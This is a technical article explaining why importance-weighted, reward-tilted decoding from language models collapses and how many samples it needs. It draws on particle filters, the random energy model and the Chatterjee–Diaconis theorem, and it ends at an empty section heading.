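# Why Reward-Tilted Sampling from Language Models Collapses, and How Many Samples It Needs

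## The tilted target and the weights used to sample it

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes an answer by drawing one token after another. The probability of the whole answer is the product of those token probabilities, so for any fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Developers usually reshape that distribution by training the model further. They can also leave the model unchanged, draw several answers, score each with a reward function (a program or a second model that maps an answer to a number), and favour those with high scores. Researchers call this decoding-time or test-time alignment.

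One way to favour high-scoring answers is to sample from the tilted target, a distribution that multiplies the model's own probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A modest number of weighted samples represents this distribution well when the tilt is mild, but under a strong tilt one or two samples get almost all the weight, and the resulting answers no longer follow the target. Statisticians encountered this failure well before language models existed, in importance sampling and in particle filters (programs that track a changing system, such as the weather, with a set of weighted guesses).

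### Where the tilted target comes from

Write π_ref for the model before any steering, the reference model, and r(y) for the reward of an answer y. The prompt stays fixed, so the notation leaves it out. Any rule for producing answers is a policy, π. The usual objective in training from human feedback is a policy's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

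Here E_π is the average over answers drawn from π. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The regularisation strength β is the penalty per nat of divergence, so a small β permits a large divergence.

Finding the best policy takes a few lines of algebra. Write the penalty out in full and take −β outside:

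J(π) = −β·E_π[ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) − r(y)/β]

The last two terms inside the bracket amount to minus the logarithm of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). That product does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its sum, Z:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z·π_β(y) in place of the product gives

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β. The tilted target π_β is therefore the unique optimum, the maximum value is β·ln Z, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from the target. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof of the same identity, though its β is 1/β here. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives the gap in the notation used here. If the divergence is capped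 instead of penalized, the optimum is still an exponential tilt when the cap binds, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) notes.

The shortfall is an average over answers from the policy in use, whereas the difficulty of sampling depends on KL(π_β ‖ π_ref), an average over answers from the target. Because the direction matters, "the KL divergence" below means KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) unless stated otherwise.

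### The same formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also interpreted π_β as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the product to sum to one, which gives the posterior. If the prior is π_ref and the likelihood is exp(r(y)/β), the posterior is π_β. Their appendix introduces a yes-or-no variable for "optimal", sets the probability of yes, given a text, to the exponential of its reward, and conditions on yes. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the target is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. The construction needs rewards no higher than zero. Rewards with an upper bound can be shifted to meet this condition without changing π_β, because subtracting a constant from every reward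 multiplies every exponential factor and Z by the same number.

The practical gain is that choosing a target distribution becomes separate from approximating it. Either step can fail on its own, because the target may not capture what people want or the approximation may not match the target. Training a network on J is one way to approximate the target. Statisticians call this variational inference, which searches the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Decoding-time methods correspond to the other classical approach, sampling. The simplest discards an unacceptable answer and draws again. Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, though they conceded that their own view gave limited guidance on settings such as hyperparameters. The separation between choosing a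 target and approximating it doesn't depend on that larger claim.

### What stands in the way of direct sampling

Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of exactly 100 tokens, the sum has about 10^470 terms. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the set of possible answers is countably infinite if their length has no limit. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues wrote that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation, and they designed their training method so that Z cancels out.

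Even if Z is known, writing an answer token by token requires averaging over all possible completions at each step. The target's probability for a next token is the reference model's probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all completions that follow that token, and divided by the same average before the token was added. According to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026), sampling takes time linear in the answer's length when exact values for partial answers are available, but is typically intractable without such guidance. Process reward models, which score partial answers, are attempts to learn something like those averages.

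Z has a simpler form when rewards are pass/fail, as in mathematics problems with a checkable result. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the reference model passes with probability p, then Z = 1 + p(e^{1/β} − 1). *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* uses this formula, which replaces the enormous sum with one unknown number, p. But a sampler still has to find a passing answer, which rarely happens when p is one in a million.

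*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) frames the remaining problem as sampling an answer from π_β, given that we can sample answers from π_ref and evaluate the tilt on any answer.

### Importance weights and how to measure their spread

Importance sampling draws from a convenient distribution and uses weights to correct for the difference. The convenient distribution is the proposal; in the plainest case it is π_ref itself. Draw N answers y_1, …, y_N and give each the importance weight

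w_i = exp(r(y_i)/β)

Apart from the constant Z, this is the ratio π_β(y_i)/π_ref(y_i), which is how many times more probable the answer is under the target than under the reference model. Dividing each weight by the sum of all N weights cancels the unknown constant and gives self-normalised weights W_i that add up to one. The average of any quantity φ under the target is then approximately Σ W_i·φ(y_i). Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) study this estimator in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, where the proposal is a prior and the target is a posterior. Under the Bayesian reading above, decoding from a tilted language model has the same structure.

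Picking one of the N samples at random with probabilities W_i gives a single answer instead of an average. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* calls this soft best-of-N. The answer follows π_β only approximately, because a ratio of two random sums is biased. The bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) warns that it can be far from negligible at small or intermediate N.

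How well the approximation works depends on how unequal the weights are. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the weights under the reference model after division by Z:

χ² = E_ref[(w/Z − 1)²] = E_ref[w²]/Z² − 1

It is a property of the target and the proposal, before anyone draws a sample. Its counterpart for a particular pool of samples is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

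which runs from 1 to N. If k of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ESS is k, an observation in Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, that explains the name well enough. For large N the averages in the pool settle down to their expected values and ESS ≈ N/(1 + χ²).

The KL divergence measures the same separation on a logarithmic scale. For the tilted target it equals the target's average reward divided by β, minus ln Z. Agapiou and colleagues give the inequality that connects the two measures: 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL). A target five nats from the reference model therefore has 1 + χ² of 148 or more, so that at large N a sampler gets at most one effective sample from every 148 draws. (How many draws are enough is a separate and more delicate matter, which comes later.)

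### Four answers at two strengths of tilt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, with these probabilities and rewards.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Target at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.454 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.374 | 148 | 0.083 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.152 | 2,981 | 0.503 |
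| D | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.021 | 22,026 | 0.413 |

At β = 1, the tilt is mild. Z is 1.32, the KL divergence is 0.05 nats and χ² is 0.11, so the effective sample size of a large pool is about 90% of its nominal size. At β = 0.1, Z is 534, the KL divergence is 2.29 nats and χ² is about 18.9, so 100 draws have an effective sample size of about five.

These numbers can be used to check the shortfall identity. At β = 0.1, the best attainable value of J is 0.1·ln 534, or 0.628. A policy that always gives D gets the full reward of 1 but has a penalty of 0.1·ln 100, so its J is 0.539. The difference of 0.089 is 0.1·ln(1/0.413), which is β times that policy's KL divergence from the target.

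Suppose ten sampled answers come out as six A, three B and one C. At β = 1, the ESS of this pool is 9.1, and resampling gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.46, 0.38 and 0.17. That is close to the target, apart from the missing D, which hardly matters. At β = 0.1, the ESS of the same pool is 1.3. The single C answer has 87% of the weight and D has none, although the target gives D 41%.

If a D replaces one of the B answers, D now holds 87% of the weight and C holds 12%, and the ESS is still 1.3. Neither pool resembles the target. About 90% of pools of ten contain no D, so a sampler that draws ten answers and resamples one can return D at most 9.6% of the time, however it weights them. The formula N/(1 + χ²) gives an impossible ESS of 0.5 for these pools, a sign that N is still too small for the formula to apply.

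### What the effective sample size leaves out

Although the low ESS in that example was a fair warning, a high ESS can be worthless. With a pass/fail reward, a pass rate of one in a thousand and β = 0.1, the target puts 96% of its probability on passing answers, and 1 + χ² is about 915. A sample of a hundred answers will contain no passing answers about nine times in ten. Every weight is then 1 and the ESS is 100, the maximum, even though the sample contains none of the answers that hold nearly all of the target's mass.

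The formula can mislead because it depends only on the sample weights. Elvira and colleagues trace it to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong, which used a ratio of variances to define the effective sample size as the number of draws from the target itself that would estimate some average as precisely as the N weighted draws do. The formula in common use approximates that ratio, and several steps of its derivation rest on assumptions that rarely hold. It never falls below 1, even when the true value is 0 because the estimator has infinite variance. It returns to N straight after resampling, because all weights are then equal, even if the pool consists of N copies of one sample. In their test with a bell-shaped target and a proposal of the same width but a shifted centre, the formula always overstated the true effective size, and by more as the two moved apart. With a proposal wider than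 the target, it sometimes understated the true size.

The original ratio also depended on which average one wanted to estimate, but the formula does not. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) likewise notes that the ESS does not determine how well importance sampling performs for any particular quantity. When steering a language model, for example, a pool may be good enough to estimate the average length of the target's answers but useless for estimating how often a rare kind of refusal occurs.

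### Three things called collapse

Papers on language models use "collapse" for at least three different events, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Weight collapse occurs when one or a few samples in a pool hold nearly all the weight. In a fixed pool, a strong enough tilt always causes it, unless several samples tie for the highest reward. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves for image generators that if one candidate has the highest reward, its share of the weight tends to one as the tilt grows, and resampling fills the pool with copies of it. This happens even if the best candidate is poor.

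A concentrated target is a different matter, since it follows from the reward, the reference model and β before any sampling begins. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how readily it arises at ordinary settings. Their tool is the ratio of two answers' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

ln[π_β(y_1)/π_β(y_2)] = ln[π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)] + (r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β

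If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 (a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used) the higher-reward answer is more than 2.6 × 10^43 times as probable under the tilted target. If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the answers keep their reference-model ratio for any β. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays as rare, relative to a correct and common one, as it was in the reference model.

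When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more probable under the tilted target. In one of their simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the less rewarded one was more probable under the reference model. The formula gives a crossover at β ≈ 0.132, and the more probable answer under the simulated policies did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the table above, the crossover between C and D is at β = 0.2/ln 9 ≈ 0.091, so C is still more probable at β = 0.1.

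*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this with a result that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The result is correct, but it shows only that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero as long as the reference model does. An answer that is 10^43 times less probable than its rival also has a probability above zero, and nobody will ever draw it. Korbak and colleagues credited the KL term with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity, but whether it does so depends on β. As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. They adjust the reward of each answer above a chosen quality threshold to offset its reference probability, so that all good answers become equally likely.

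Whether heavy weight on one answer is a failure depends on the target. In the four-answer example with β lowered to 0.02, the target gives D 99.96% of the probability. If a pool contains a single D, that sample should hold nearly all the weight, so an ESS close to 1 is correct. Sampling fails in the nine out of ten pools that contain no D, where the best answer in the pool dominates the weights instead. That answer is C in more than half of these pools and B in almost all the rest. If the pool contains only one copy of it, the ESS is just as low.

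Training collapse occurs in a model's parameters. When the objective is reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over a few that tie. Korbak and colleagues called this distribution collapse and stressed that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces this collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and describes KL regularisation as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. In practice, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards frequently raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowers its chance of solving it in k attempts, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a central paradox of the method.

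Training can also collapse further than its target does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random integer, 1 or 2, with the same reward for either, so the target keeps the two answers in the reference model's proportions. But under ordinary KL regularisation, across a range of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. A concentrated target might partly explain this, but it could not explain a run that settled on 2.

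Decoding-time methods don't change the model's parameters, so they avoid training collapse. How concentrated the target is depends on the choice of reward and β. Only weight collapse depends on how many samples a method draws and from which distribution. The following sections therefore examine, for each method and model, how many samples the target needs and what the method produces with fewer.

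## The collapse of particle filters in large systems

Weather forecasters also need to know how many samples a target requires. In their particle filters, each of the N weighted guesses, called particles, is a simulated copy of the atmosphere. Forecasting models can have more than a million variables, but computing limits keep N several orders of magnitude smaller. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that in such large systems one batch of observations is enough to give a single particle nearly all the weight.

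### One update step

A particle filter alternates between two steps, which Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) call propagation and update in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*. Propagation runs the model forward from each particle to the time of the next observations. In the simplest version, the bootstrap filter, the update then multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of the new observations, which is how probable they would be if that particle were the true state. Most filters also resample, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights. Resampling cannot repair bad weights, as Snyder points out in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, because it draws from the distribution those weights define.

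The update is self-normalised importance sampling. The proposal is the forecast distribution, which corresponds to π_ref, and the target is the distribution given the new observations. A particle's log-likelihood corresponds to r(y)/β. Results about a single update therefore apply to a pool of N complete answers, as long as the answers' values of r/β are distributed in the same way as the particles' log-likelihoods.

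Suppose the instruments make d measurements with independent errors. The likelihood of all the measurements is a product of d factors, so the log-likelihood is a sum of d terms. If the terms are of similar size and only weakly dependent, the central limit theorem makes the sum roughly Gaussian across particles. Variances add, so the variance of the sum grows in proportion to d and its standard deviation grows as √d. Call that standard deviation a. Then

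ln w_i ≈ c + a·z_i

where z_i is a draw from a standard Gaussian. The constant c is the same for every particle and cancels when the weights are normalised.

In the standard test case, each of d independent components has a forecast variance of 1, and an instrument measures it with an error variance of 1. A component with value x and measurement y contributes −(y − x)²/2 to the log-weight. The variance of this contribution across particles averages 2.5, so with 100 components the standard deviation of the log-weight, a, is √250, or about 15.8. A particle whose log-weight is one standard deviation above another's then has about seven million times its weight.

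### Why one particle gets nearly all the weight

The largest of N draws from a standard Gaussian lies close to √(2 ln N), which is 3.72 for N = 1,000. This is because the chance that a single draw exceeds x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2), so the expected number of draws above x drops to about one near x = √(2 ln N).

Near x = √(2 ln N), the Gaussian tail is approximately exponential. Moving a small distance u beyond x multiplies exp(−x²/2) by about exp(−x·u), so the tail decays at rate x. In a sample from a distribution with an exponential tail, the two largest values differ on average by one over the decay rate, so the two largest of N Gaussian draws are about 1/√(2 ln N) apart. This gap shrinks very slowly as N grows, from about 0.27 for a thousand draws to 0.19 for a million.

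Multiplying the gap by a gives the difference in log-weight between the two heaviest particles, a/√(2 ln N). With N = 1,000 and a = 16, this difference is 4.3, so the heaviest particle typically has about 74 times the weight of the second heaviest.

There are still N − 2 other particles, whose weights could add up to something substantial. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, proved that they do not. Relative to the largest weight, all the others together average about √(2 ln N)/a when that ratio is small. Snyder writes the result in terms of the largest normalised weight, w_max:

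E(1/w_max) ≈ 1 + √(2 ln N)/a

If a far exceeds √(2 ln N), the right-hand side is close to 1, and so is w_max. Keeping w_max away from 1 as the system grows requires ln N to grow in proportion to a².

### The conditions, and the dimension that counts

This argument depends on a draw √(2 ln N) standard deviations from the mean, but the central limit theorem only describes the middle of a distribution. Bengtsson and colleagues therefore assumed that the relative error of the Gaussian approximation stays small out to d^η standard deviations, for some η below 1/6. Their lemma is that w_max tends to 1 if N and d both grow and ln N/d^{2η} tends to zero. In effect, collapse follows whenever ln N grows more slowly than the cube root of d, so it can happen even when N grows faster than any power of d.

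They argued, without a full proof, that (ln N)/d → 0 is enough for collapse when the forecast and the measurement errors are both Gaussian. Bickel and colleagues proved collapse in this case under the slightly stronger condition that (ln N)(ln d)/d → 0.

Bickel and colleagues also replaced the nominal dimension with a more informative effective dimension. In a Gaussian system, one can rotate the measurements into independent directions. The effective dimension is the sum over these directions of λ_j², the forecast variance in direction j divided by the error variance. The earlier proof required every λ_j to stay above some positive constant. But real systems have many directions in which the forecasts hardly vary, and measurements there barely distinguish one particle from another. If the effective dimension stays finite as d grows, the weights do not collapse. If λ_j² = 1/j, the effective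 dimension grows only as ln d, and the critical number of particles in the Gaussian model, exp(a²/2), grows only as √d.

In *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, Slivinski and Snyder give a², averaged over possible observations, as the sum of λ_j²(1 + 3λ_j²/2). The Gaussian approximation holds as long as no single direction or small group of directions dominates the sum.

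Several apparent remedies do not prevent collapse in large systems. A heavy-tailed error distribution penalizes bad predictions less, but if the errors are independent, the log-weights are still sums of many terms, and Bengtsson and colleagues found collapse with independent Cauchy errors too. A multivariate Cauchy distribution, in which one random scale affects all the errors together, slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. Raising the likelihood to a fixed power below 1 multiplies a by that power, and Bickel and colleagues note that the conclusion is unchanged. The equivalent for a language model is to increase β by a fixed factor. This helps at any given size, but a still grows with size. Snyder tried a proposal distribution that takes the new observations into account. In one example this made a² five times smaller, but the required N still grew exponentially.

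### The same weights in the random energy model

Physicists had already studied these weights in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced as a simplified model of disordered magnets. The model gives each of 2^n configurations an independent Gaussian energy and a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). These are the weights above with N = 2^n and a equal to the standard deviation of the energies divided by the temperature. Lowering the temperature raises a, as lowering β does.

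The model freezes at a = √(2 ln N). Multiplying a standard Gaussian density by exp(a·z) moves its mean from 0 to a, so a typical sample from the target has z near a. When a is below √(2 ln N), the pool contains many such samples and the weight spreads over them. Above this threshold the pool contains none, and the weight concentrates on the few best samples. Solving for N gives a threshold of exp(a²/2). Since a²/2 is the KL divergence of the target from the proposal in this model, this is a case of the exp(KL) rule covered in the next section.

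Freezing does not mean that one sample has everything. In the frozen phase the best draws are spaced like the points of a Poisson process that becomes exponentially denser below the top. *Exponential Random Energy Model* proves that exponentiating such points and dividing by their sum produces shares with a Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, a standard law for dividing a whole into random parts. Its parameter here is

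m = √(2 ln N)/a

The shares stay random even for very large N, so two pools drawn in the same way can divide their weight quite differently. For any one pool, the sum of squared shares is one divided by the effective sample size. *Microcanonical analysis of the Random Energy Model in a random magnetic field* (2014) gives the expected value of this sum, which tends to 1 − m.

With N = 1,000 and a = 6, m is 0.62 and the expected sum is 0.38, about what two or three equally weighted samples would give. Monthus and Garel quote the density of the shares in *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model*. It implies that one sample holds more than half of the weight with probability sin(πm)/(πm), which is 48% at m = 0.62. The chance that one sample holds more than 90% is about 12%.

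These are limits for large N, and at a thousand samples the corrections are sizeable. Integration by parts for Gaussian variables gives an exact relation for any N, with W_i for the normalised weights:

E(Σ W_i²) = 1 − E(Σ W_i·z_i)/a

The weighted average of the z_i cannot exceed the largest of them. For N = 1,000, the largest draw averages 3.24, below √(2 ln N) = 3.72. At a = 6, the expected sum of squares is therefore at least 0.46, so the limiting value of 0.38 understates the concentration. At the threshold, a = 3.72, the limiting formula gives zero, but the true value is at least 0.13. Monthus and Garel found that the expected sum at the threshold declines only as one over the square root of ln N, so going from a thousand samples to a million reduces it by about 30%. A real pool has no sharp freezing point, and its weights become quite uneven before a reaches √(2 ln N).

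The threshold also matters for estimating Z, the average of the weights before normalisation. Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2011), in *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, analysed a laboratory version of the problem, in which experimenters estimate an energy difference from the average of exp(−work) over repeated measurements. If the work is Gaussian with a large standard deviation a, the estimate is biased with fewer than exp(a²/2) measurements and essentially unbiased with more. Its random error does not become Gaussian until the number of measurements passes exp(a²), which equals 1 + χ² for Gaussian log-weights. With a² = 20, the two thresholds are 22,027 and 485 million.

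### Exponential or super-exponential

The filtering papers are inconsistent about how fast N has to grow to avoid collapse. Bickel and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the largest weight converges to 1 unless N grows exponentially in the dimension. But in their introduction they wrote that N has to grow super-exponentially, the term Bengtsson and colleagues had also used.

The random energy model reconciles them. Let N = exp(k·d) for some fixed k, in a system where a grows as √d. Then √(2 ln N) also grows as √d, so the ratio m stays constant as the system grows. If k is small, the weights are frozen, but the largest share still varies from pool to pool and does not tend to 1. If k is large enough, the weights are not frozen and the largest share tends to zero. Exponential growth in N is therefore enough to prevent complete collapse, and if the rate is high enough, it is also enough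 to represent the target.

Super-exponential growth, meaning ln N/d → ∞, is a convenient sufficient condition because N then eventually exceeds exp(k·d) for every k. Bengtsson and colleagues assumed it when they proved that the filter's estimates converge to the right values. Their proof only needs N to grow faster than about 6.93^d, because its bound on a variance, a constant times (4√3)^d/N, then goes to zero. Fearnhead and Künsch require exponential growth to stop the largest weight from converging to 1, and super-exponential growth only for the stricter aim of making the two largest weights asymptotically equal.

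The constant k is harder to determine because the Gaussian approximation fails for the best draws, which matter most. If N is exponential in d, these draws lie on the order of √d standard deviations from the mean, well beyond the range that the central limit theorem covers. Concetti and Franchini (2026), in *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy*, studied this regime for sums of independent terms, with exponentially many randomly selected configurations. They proved that the weights still freeze and follow a Poisson–Dirichlet law, but the freezing point depends on the large-deviation rate function, which describes how quickly extreme totals become improbable. The variance alone does not determine it.

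In the standard test case, where a² = 2.5d, the Gaussian formula exp(a²/2) gives a threshold above 10^108 particles for d = 200 components. The actual KL divergence is about (d/2)·ln 2, which puts the threshold near 2^100, or about 10^30. The Gaussian formula overestimates the threshold because no particle can fit the data better than perfectly, so the upper tail of the log-weights is much thinner than a Gaussian tail.

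In *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008), Snyder, Bengtsson, Bickel and Anderson estimated from simulations that a successful filter needs at least 10^11 particles for the same case. That is far below 10^30, so a filter can meet their standard of success while its weights are still frozen. The estimates differ in what they require and in how they treat the tail, but each grows exponentially with d.

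The corrected threshold of 2^{d/2} also explains an experiment by Bengtsson and colleagues, who increased the number of particles N as d^2.5 and simulated each setting 400 times. At d = 10 they used 316 particles, well above the threshold of 32. At d = 50 they used 17,676, far below the threshold of 34 million, and at d = 100 they used 100,000, when the threshold was 10^15. The largest weight moved closer to 1 with each increase in d, even though N rose more than three-hundredfold overall.

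### When a reward behaves like a Gaussian log-weight

For a language model, a is the standard deviation of r(y)/β over the reference model's answers to one prompt. Under the Gaussian model, a pool of N answers avoids freezing if β is at least the reward's standard deviation divided by √(2 ln N). This minimum β is 0.27 standard deviations for a thousand answers and 0.19 for a million, so generating a thousand times as many answers lowers it by only 30%. If the reward's standard deviation is 1 and β is 0.1, then a is 10 and the threshold pool size is exp(50), or about 5 × 10^21 answers.

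Whether those figures apply depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The Gaussian model is most plausible when the reward is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions from different parts of an answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this case with a sequence of m independent symbols, each with its own reward. In long sequences, the average reward per symbol concentrates around its mean, and raising it by ε through best-of-N takes a number of samples exponential in m·ε². Sequence length therefore has the same effect here as the number of measurements had in the particle filter. At a fixed β, a grows as √m if the reward is the sum over symbols and shrinks as 1/√m if it is the average, so an average reward gives a milder tilt for longer answers.

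The tokens of a real answer are not independent. An early choice, such as whether to refuse or which method to try on a problem, can affect the score of everything that follows. The rewards may then form two or three separate clusters instead of a bell curve. Slivinski and Snyder's condition excludes this situation, in which one component dominates the variance.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) notes that reward models may measure human preferences or, for mathematics and code, correctness. For a pass/fail reward, the Gaussian model can use a to predict an effective sample size that is much too low or much too high. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model passes half the time. Then a is 5, well above the threshold of 3.72 for a thousand answers, and the Gaussian model predicts a frozen pool with about four effective samples. But about 500 answers pass, and they share nearly all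 the weight equally. With the pass rate of one in a thousand from the earlier example, a is only 0.32 and the Gaussian model predicts an effective sample size of about 90% of N, but the long-run figure is N/915.

A learned preference score falls in between. The weights depend on the top one or two answers in the pool, so a histogram of a thousand scores can look Gaussian and still reveal little about them, because it mostly shows the middle of the distribution. The pool is in better condition than the value of *a* implies if the score levels off near a maximum, since many answers can then tie for the largest weight, and in worse condition if a few rare answers score far above the rest.

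## The sample size that importance sampling requires

For Gaussian log-weights, the freezing point of exp(a²/2) samples equals exp(KL). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that a threshold near exp(KL) exists for a much wider range of targets, provided that the log density ratio between the target and the reference model varies little across target samples relative to its average. Without that condition, exp(KL) can be far below the number of samples needed, and the shortfall may not be detectable from the weights.

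### Why the threshold lies near exp(KL)

The density ratio ρ(y) = π_β(y)/π_ref(y) equals w(y)/Z. It averages 1 under the reference model, and its logarithm averages KL under the target, by definition. If ln ρ stays close to that average, the answers that make up most of the target have ratios near exp(KL), and the reference model produces one of them about once in exp(KL) draws.

Chatterjee and Diaconis made this precise, first for the case in which Z is known. The estimate of the target's average of a quantity φ is then

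I_N(φ) = (1/N)·Σ ρ(y_i)·φ(y_i)

Let I(φ) be the true average, ‖φ‖ the root mean square of φ under the target, and Y a random answer from the target. If N = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|I_N(φ) − I(φ)| ≤ ‖φ‖·[e^{−t/4} + 2·√P(ln ρ(Y) > KL + t/2)]

The proof splits the samples by whether their ratio ρ exceeds exp(KL + t/2). Answers above this threshold have little probability under the target if ln ρ is concentrated. Leaving them out changes the estimate and the true average each by at most ‖φ‖ times the square root of that probability, which gives the second term. Below the threshold, ρ is at most exp(KL + t/2), so the variance of the remaining estimate is at most ‖φ‖²·exp(KL + t/2)/N, which equals ‖φ‖²·e^{−t/2}. The square root of this bound gives the first term.

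The other half of the theorem concerns pools that are too small. If N = exp(KL − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(I_N(1) ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^{−t/2} + P(ln ρ(Y) ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ)

The quantity φ is now the constant 1, whose true average is 1, and the cut is at exp(KL − t/2). Because ρ averages 1 under the reference model, one draw exceeds the cut with probability at most exp(−KL + t/2), and the chance that any of N draws does so is at most e^{−t/2}. If none does, the estimate contains only ratios below the cut. Their expected contribution is the probability that the target gives to answers with such ratios, which is small.

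I_N(1) is the average weight divided by Z, so a value far below 1 means the pool underestimates Z. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for estimating the probabilities of rare events and calls this a systematic underestimate, since the pool does not yet contain the samples that carry most of the weight. The estimator remains unbiased, because a few pools with an extremely heavy sample give estimates far above Z and balance the many low ones. The maximum of the objective J is β·ln Z, so a typical small pool also underestimates what steering could achieve.

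### Confident errors from self-normalised weights

When Z is unknown, the sampler divides the weights by their sum. The weights then add up to one in every pool, which hides the shortfall in total weight. In a second theorem, Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this estimator's error is small with high probability when the sample size is above the threshold, under the same condition on ln ρ.

They give a specific quantity that the estimator gets wrong below the threshold. Let φ be 1 for answers with ln ρ ≤ KL − t/2 and 0 otherwise. Its true average is the probability of such answers under the target, which is close to zero if ln ρ is concentrated. But with probability at least 1 − e^{−t/2}, φ is 1 for every answer in a pool of exp(KL − t) samples, so the estimate is exactly 1. At t = 6, this happens in at least 95% of pools. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because most repetitions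 give the same wrong value.

Their main example can be restated as a tilted target. Suppose the reference model produces 100 tosses of a fair coin and the reward is the number of heads. At β = 1.18, the tilted target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If we draw 100 samples from the reference model, there is a 91% chance that none of them has more than 65 heads. In that case, the self-normalised estimate of the target's probability of producing more than 65 heads is zero, while the true probability is 84%.

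### How wide the threshold is

For this pair of coins

KL = 100·[0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.5)] ≈ 8.2

so the threshold is near 3,700 samples. The variance criterion, 1 + χ², is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the gap to argue that the variance can lead to unnecessarily large samples.

However, 3,700 is only a rough guide, because estimates improve gradually over a wide range of sample sizes. Under the target, ln ρ has a standard deviation of about 3.9, and one standard deviation on either side of KL covers sample sizes from about 80 to 180,000. Nearly half of all pools of 3,700 contain no run with more than 67 heads, although the target exceeds 67 heads 71% of the time. Even among pools of a million, three quarters contain no run with more than 74 heads, although 16% of the target's probability lies above 74.

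The theorem's explicit bound is weaker still. For the constant φ = 1, it guarantees an average error below 0.2 only from about 220 billion samples, whereas the bound from the variance needs 70 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that they did not try to find the best error bounds. Their result locates the threshold on a logarithmic scale, and it becomes more informative as the system grows. With 10,000 tosses, KL is 823 and the standard deviation of ln ρ is 39, so the uncertainty is about 5% of the exponent.

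Long sequences don't always require exponentially many samples. Another of their examples generates paths on a square grid of side n, from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each step goes up or right with probability ½ until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. Under the target distribution, all such paths are equally likely. The two distributions differ only in when the path reaches an edge, and exp(KL) is about √(πn)/4. For n = 100, a path has 200 steps and exp(KL) is 4.4. In the coin example, every toss adds to the KL divergence, so each toss multiplies the required sample size.

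### Gaussian rewards

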